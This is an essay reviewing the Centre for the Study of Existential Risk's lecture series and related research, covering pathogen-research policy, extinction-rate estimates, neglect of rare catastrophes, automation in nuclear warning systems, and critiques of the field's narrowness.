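The argument had already interrupted the research twice. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop the contested work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and officials were still deciding what should replace that pause when Lipsitch spoke. They lifted it in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and introduced a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

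President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for another pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until a new policy was ready. It also called for an end to federal funding of such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. The order applies mainly through federal funding, so it has much less control over research funded privately or by other governments.

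### What humanity's survival shows

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, used a much longer record, that of humanity's survival so far. The abstract of *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?* (Ord, 2015) puts the total risk of human extinction from natural causes at less than 1% per century, and probably less than 0.1%. He argued that the risk from human activity is at least ten times the natural risk.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 0.15% chance of ending the species in each century, its chance of surviving all 2,000 would be about 5% (0.9985 to the power of 2,000). At 1% per century, the chance of survival would be about two in a billion. The 0.15% figure comes from dividing 3 by 2,000, the same rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratories.

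The 5% is the chance of surviving this long if the risk is 0.15% per century, not the chance that the risk is 0.15%. A risk of 0.1% per century would give humanity about a 13.5% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so its survival would not be very surprising. Humanity's record therefore practically rules out a risk of 1% per century but not one of 0.1%. The method's great advantage is that it needs no list of dangers, because the record reflects the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes, diseases and unknown hazards.

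Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked this out more fully in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They concluded from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the annual risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits are about 0.7% and 0.11% per century, very close to the two figures Ord gave in Cambridge. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 per year, or just over 0.01% per century.

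#### Only survivors can look back

Humanity's long history may be a misleading guide to its risk of extinction, because any species that studies its own past must have survived long enough to do so. Extinction could be quite likely, with humans among the few lucky species.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. If that takes a million years on average, but extinction typically comes after a thousand, nearly every such species dies out first. The few that succeed develop exceptionally fast and have a history of only about a thousand years. A 200,000-year history is therefore still good evidence against a high extinction rate. In the simplest model, the correction raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to develop.

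The reply fails if science cannot develop early in a species' history. If every species needed almost exactly 200,000 years to produce scientists, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, whether extinction was common or rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible, and pointed to signs of modern human behaviour in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied, but it hardly shows that science could have arisen within the species' first few thousand years.

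Their comparisons with other species are more convincing, because human scientists could exist whether or not some other mammal had died out. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% per century. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with a low risk of human extinction from natural causes.

The argument covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Seth Baum has warned that it ignores how natural hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Stone Age people had no power grids or worldwide food trade to lose, so their survival provides evidence about extinction but very little about a permanent collapse of civilisation, which would also count as an existential catastrophe.

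#### Why the same argument cannot clear human inventions

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If survival over that period is the only evidence, the 5% standard rules out only extinction risks above about 3.6% a year. A risk just under that limit would make extinction within a century about 97% likely. The actual risk need not be that high, but the survival record does almost nothing to rule it out, and newer technologies have even shorter records.

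Ord's claim that human activity is at least ten times as dangerous as nature must therefore rest on other evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was at least a third and perhaps as high as a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit on the natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

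The comparison between natural and human-caused risk is still more reliable than the individual estimates. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Ord later put the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Human activity would be ten times as dangerous if it carried a risk of only 1 in 1,000 per century. Someone who finds Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and AI wildly pessimistic could still accept a risk of that size.

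He also concluded in Cambridge that reducing the human-made risks should come first. That is broadly right, but a smaller risk can deserve funding if it is cheap to reduce. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one hits the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Researchers could not survey the dangerous technologies of the next hundred years in the same way.

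### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

Even a good estimate may not lead anyone to act. On 26 July 2017 the American law professor Jonathan Wiener lectured on what he called the "tragedy of the uncommons". In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, he describes this as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, each fishing crew gains by catching more, and together they ruin the fishery, but people can see the stocks shrinking and may eventually agree on limits.

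*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016), the article behind the lecture, names three causes in its abstract. The first is the "unavailability heuristic". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of a disaster that has never happened. The second is "mass numbing", in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims, so that a billion deaths may move them less than the death of one child they know by name. The third, "underdeterrence", is institutional. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if the company, its money and the courts would all survive the disaster. A laboratory that started a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so its managers have too little financial reason to prevent one.

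Wiener thought that the inability to learn from experience was a better reason for precaution than scientific uncertainty, the reason many people give. People cannot learn from human extinction by trial and error, as a city can with a new road junction. The city may be very unsure how the junction will affect accidents, but it can build the junction, count the crashes and change the design.

This is persuasive for extinction but weaker for lesser catastrophes, because people can often learn from parts of a disaster without suffering all of it, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did when they counted laboratory infections. In May 2017, the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer lectured for CSER on how science "turns unknown unknowns into probabilities", in the words of CRASSH's notice. It can also make sense to prepare without any probabilities. David Denkenberger spoke in 2016 about feeding people when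 the sky is dark, and a plan for that would be useful whether the cause was an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

Wiener also claimed that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about dangers people have experienced. The influenza dispute complicates this, because the experts who did the experiments were among the least worried. It matters whether an expert studies a risk or makes a living from the activity that creates it. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore wanted people with no personal stake to direct the official risk assessment.

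Precautions can be dangerous too. Wiener warned of "risk–risk trade-offs", in which a measure against one catastrophe makes another more likely. Fouchier could reasonably have made this argument against a ban on his research if its benefits were as large as he believed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a worry that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

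### New technology in old nuclear systems

Heather Roff, then at Oxford, spoke that September about the modernisation of US nuclear forces, in which engineers are replacing a system that has a track record. The programme began in 2014 and was expected to cost more than $1 trillion over the life of the new systems, with $400 billion of it due by 2024. CSER's *Nukes of Hazard* explains that, besides work on missiles and the replacement of 8-inch floppy disks, the programme had to include modernising the communications that run from the Pentagon to every launch platform.

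Roff concentrated on automation and AI in surveillance, early warning and decision-making aids, according to the announcement from CRASSH (2017). A mistake in any of these could persuade a leader that an attack had begun. Operators of the older, clumsier equipment had decades of experience with its false alarms. A new warning system may well be more accurate on average but still fail in ways that nobody has seen, and its users would first discover some of those failures during a crisis.

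The concern persists in the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies*. The paper says such tools may give commanders a faster and fuller picture, but could also shorten the time for decisions and open new routes to accidental escalation. Speed helps only if leaders use the minutes they gain to check the warning, and they lose those minutes if both sides come to expect faster decisions.

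### How good the estimates are

In 2020 CSER researchers SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards. They compared the methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and value in communication and policy. They found no single best method, according to the abstract in CSER's report of early 2020. They also found that researchers in the field still frequently relied on claims from poor applications of each method, although better applications existed.

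Ord published his best-known estimate the same year in his book *The Precipice*, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. This included a one in ten chance from AI that does not share human aims and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He offered these figures only as the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, and note that critics find his estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

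A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk had produced a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both totals come mostly from judgements about technologies that did not yet exist, and people in a small field read one another's work, so they may share the same mistakes.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was also very uncertain, with a thousandfold gap between its lowest and highest expected death tolls. But they gave each step separately, so Fouchier could dispute the infection rate without disputing the death toll, and other readers could substitute their own figures. Readers can't correct a bare "one in six" this way unless they first find out what went into it.

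## What the series did for existential-risk research

The lectures helped CSER make contacts and gave the public some good arguments to watch, but there is little sign that they produced new research. Much of the evidence comes from CSER's own progress reports, which rarely separate the effect of the lectures from that of its other work.

### Building a community

In August 2016 CSER said its overarching early aim was to grow a community of scholars, companies and policymakers to work on catastrophic risks. It already had partners in Cambridge who worked in synthetic biology, machine learning, conservation and international law, and it was inviting leading experts from such fields to give Blavatnik lectures and internal talks. It wanted to learn from these fields and persuade people in them to take catastrophic risk more seriously.

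The centre grew from one researcher to eight in the year to that August. Little of this growth was due to the lectures, because the hiring followed grants that CSER had secured in 2015. But the choice of speakers fit the new research programme. Paul Ehrlich and Hilary Greaves lectured on population and extinction in May and June 2016, when SJ Beard was working on population ethics at the centre and CSER was preparing a September conference on the subject.

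Some lectures accompanied closed workshops. On 18 October 2016 CSER held an invitation-only workshop with Kevin Esvelt and Luke Alphey on gene drives, which are engineered genetic changes that far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring inherit. A gene drive could spread through wild mosquitoes and stop them carrying malaria, but it could also cross borders without anyone's consent. According to Talks.cam, the two scientists gave their public lecture at Downing College that evening. Adding a lecture to a workshop where specialists could talk freely let the public hear two of them for little extra expense.

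In September 2018, Wade Huntley's lecture on North Korea followed a CSER workshop on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems. The workshop seems to have mattered more for research than the lecture. CSER told its management board that the workshop might lead to a paper and had furthered a collaboration with the UN's disarmament research institute, but it reported only the lecture's speaker and subject. The same report listed lectures under public engagement, whereas the 2016 update had presented them as a way to build the research community. The next report, covering the following five months, listed several workshops, an exhibition and a book launch but no public lecture.

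It is hard to find anyone who entered the field because of a CSER lecture. The closest case is Yasmine Rix, who met CSER's staff while working at the Cambridge Conservation Initiative and began regularly attending their talks and discussions. She later curated *Ground Zero Earth*, an exhibition in which five artists explored existential risk. Lalitha Sundaram, one of the centre's earliest postdocs, entered the field another way. She first heard the term "existential risk" at a lunchtime discussion series on responsible research, while she was working in a Cambridge synthetic biology laboratory.

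Sundaram told this story on a panel marking the centre's tenth anniversary. According to the summary by CSER (2021), Jaan Tallinn recalled that in 2011 the field lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation. He thought its reputation had since improved greatly, partly because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its name. The summary does not mention the public lectures. They may still have helped, since a scientist is more likely to take an odd-sounding subject seriously after seeing a respected colleague speak about it, but such influence is hard to trace.

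By 2023 there was clearly a community around the centre. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) explores how that community might develop. The fourteen participants named as authors included people from the Red Cross federation and the Australian National University. Jobs, workshops and conferences probably did more than the lectures to bring such people together.

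### Where the new papers came from

Most speakers presented work they had already done, as is normal for public lectures. Marc Lipsitch, Jonathan Wiener and Max Tegmark, for example, lectured on arguments they had recently published.

Toby Ord's seminar is the talk most likely to have led to a publication. He gave it four years before his paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall on the natural extinction risk. But the seminar's abstract already gave his limits on that risk, so the talk was an early statement of the argument and probably not its source. Questions from the audience may have improved the paper, though nothing published shows that they did.

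David Denkenberger's case is similar. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) grouped the field's publications by shared references and found that a distinct literature on food security and global resilience began in 2015. Denkenberger, one of the field's two most prolific authors, lectured at CSER in 2016. The other, Seth Baum, had been publishing for years before his remote seminar in 2020.

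CSER's conference in December 2016 is much more clearly connected to published work. CSER reported that many of the fifteen papers in a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures* were first presented there. Some are easy to match with the conference videos in the CRASSH listing. Claire Craig spoke about managing extreme risks in government, Jo Husbands about research that could be used for harm as well as good, and Peter Kareiva about species extinction. All three had papers on closely related subjects in the issue.

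Kareiva's paper with Valerie Carranza later influenced an argument about CSER's priorities. In 2019 a reader asked what biodiversity had to do with existential risk, and a member of CSER's staff cited the paper in reply. Another reader pointed out that the paper found little evidence that losing species threatens human survival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then the centre's co-director, answered that he leaned towards the paper's conclusion but still thought biodiversity loss was worth studying because it might interact with other dangers.

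Two other papers in the issue offered new ways to analyse catastrophes. Shahar Avin and colleagues classified them by the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. This scheme groups together the sun-blocking disasters that Denkenberger studies, whatever their cause. Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues asked what makes societies vulnerable to a hazard and what exposes them to it. Even this work did not come entirely from the conference, since Avin's group was already preparing its paper in August 2016.

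In the autumn of 2017, two universities in Gothenburg hosted visiting researchers from many disciplines for a two-month programme with daily seminars. Olle Häggström, the chief local organiser, and Catherine Rhodes of CSER then edited a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. According to their editorial, which CSER quotes, the issue's ten peer-reviewed papers presented research that participants had carried out or discussed in detail during the programme.

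If "daily" means every weekday, the Gothenburg programme held about forty seminars in two months. A monthly series would need more than three years to hold as many, and its guests would usually leave after one talk. The Gothenburg researchers could hear an objection on Monday, revise their argument and present it to the same people later that week. Some of the ten papers would no doubt have appeared without the programme, but it gave them a much better chance of improving.

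Lectures can also lead to publications if someone plans for it. CSER's Julius Weitzdörfer co-organised a separate lecture series at Darwin College in 2017 and co-edited the resulting book, *Extremes*, for Cambridge University Press. CSER expected three more books in early 2019. Two drew on workshops and the third on the economist Partha Dasgupta's lectures at Columbia University. None of the four came from CSER's own public lectures. Jehn and colleagues, three of whom were at CSER, recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals for the field, which seems right if the aim is to produce research.

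### The online audience

By April 2019 CSER's public lectures had more than 500,000 views online, according to a figure from its YouTube channel. The total may include conference sessions and other videos. CSER does not seem to have published a newer figure.

The university's own server accounts for very few views. CRASSH lists counts for 21 of the 23 videos in its collection, and they total about 6,500. Stuart Russell's lecture has 1,158 views, the founders' 2014 event has 655, and Margaret Boden's lecture has 547. Tegmark's has only 33 and Wiener's 27. Tegmark was among the best-known speakers in the series, so people probably watched his lecture elsewhere. The server counts are therefore a poor guide to a talk's popularity, especially for later talks.

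Even an up-to-date total of YouTube views would not show how many people watched the lectures, because ten views could come from ten people or from one. It also would not show how many viewers stopped after a few minutes, and a few popular videos could account for most of the total. View counts also do not measure whether viewers learned anything, changed their minds or chose a different career.

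Subscribing to a newsletter takes slightly more commitment than watching a video. CSER's newsletter gained about 1,700 subscribers in two and a half years, growing from 4,863 in October 2016 to 6,602 in spring 2019. That increase is respectable for an academic centre but tiny compared with half a million views. It is also unclear how many subscribers came from the lectures, because Martin Rees published a well-reviewed book in the same period and CSER's researchers often appeared in the media.

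The quality of the talks is a better reason to value the recordings. Sundaram recalled that in her first week the press wrote about supermen saving the world and a list of the top ten risks, and she worried that people would dismiss the subject as hype. A ninety-minute talk has room for evidence and objections that such articles leave out, and anyone with an internet connection could watch.

### A narrow field with a wider guest list

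*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known criticism of the field's membership. It argues that a few elite universities dominate the field, with most researchers in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the field depends heavily on very rich donors, who often also advise it. Tallinn helped to found CSER, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. Russell was also on the board, so he gave his lecture as an insider.

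In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were mainly concerned with how a narrow group's values shape its research. They called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three ideas. Transhumanists see value in radically enhanced forms of human life. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, which favours a future with a vast number of happy people. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

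These ideas affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, by this definition, humanity would suffer one even if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress. Many people would find it absurd to put such a future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

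CSER can reply that its guest list was much broader than the field. Boden was openly sceptical about human-level AI. Sabina Leonelli spoke about the reuse of big data, Laura Kahn about diseases that pass between animals and people, and Heather Douglas about responsibility and inequality. The thirteen lectures on the university's list from May 2016 to February 2018 had fourteen speakers, and only a few, such as Tegmark and Greaves, were closely associated with existential-risk research. Five of the fourteen (36%) were women, compared with roughly 25% of the field's authors, an estimate Jehn and colleagues based on first names.

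Twelve of the fourteen speakers worked in the United States or Britain, and the other two in Canada and Israel. The lectures were less geographically diverse than the literature, in which the United States and Britain account for about 60% of publications. Inviting outsiders to speak also gave them little power over the field's definitions, money or jobs.

The criticism matters more for some talks than for others. Lipsitch estimated expected deaths from a laboratory pandemic, and his argument works for anyone who thinks those deaths would be bad. Estimates of total existential risk are more open to the criticism because they also cover the loss of humanity's potential, and people disagree about what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they object to a field relying on one such view while advising governments on behalf of everyone.

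They found few alternative frameworks and cited two, one from Avin's group and one from Liu's, both published in the *Futures* special issue. Neither had much influence at the time. In May 2021 Liu's paper had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 in total, though they had been in print for much longer.

CSER's community also included critics. Luke Kemp joined as a postdoc in late 2018, and Carla Zoe Cremer, then a visiting student at a sister centre, regularly attended CSER's research meetings that year. Their paper has since entered the field's literature as a chapter in an anthology (Cremer and Kemp 2024). In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that they had lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish, including one about whether funders in effective altruism (EA), a movement devoted to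 doing the most good, might stop supporting them and their institutions. Inviting sceptics to lecture is welcome, but it is a weak safeguard if junior researchers fear for their funding when they disagree.

### The institutions that followed

The sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, studies AI. It began as a CSER side project and launched in October 2016, with plans for five postdocs in Cambridge and further posts in Oxford, at Imperial College London and at Berkeley. Murray Shanahan of Imperial and Russell of Berkeley were two of the three AI speakers in early 2015. The lectures may have strengthened ties with both universities, but CSER may equally have invited the two men because it already knew them.

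Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, closed in 2024. Jehn and colleagues name it as one of four organisations where many of the field's most prolific authors worked. Of the other three, only CSER is inside a university, and in 2016 it warned that its overall funding would end in September 2018 without new grants. A field with so few centres can lose a large part of its expertise when one of them closes.

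Permanent teaching makes CSER less dependent on visiting speakers. The staff list in CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* includes an assistant professor in global risk and resilience. The first students on the master's course in that subject arrived in October 2025. About thirty students is a small audience compared with half a million views, but each spends a year on the subject, and CSER will be able to find out what they do next.
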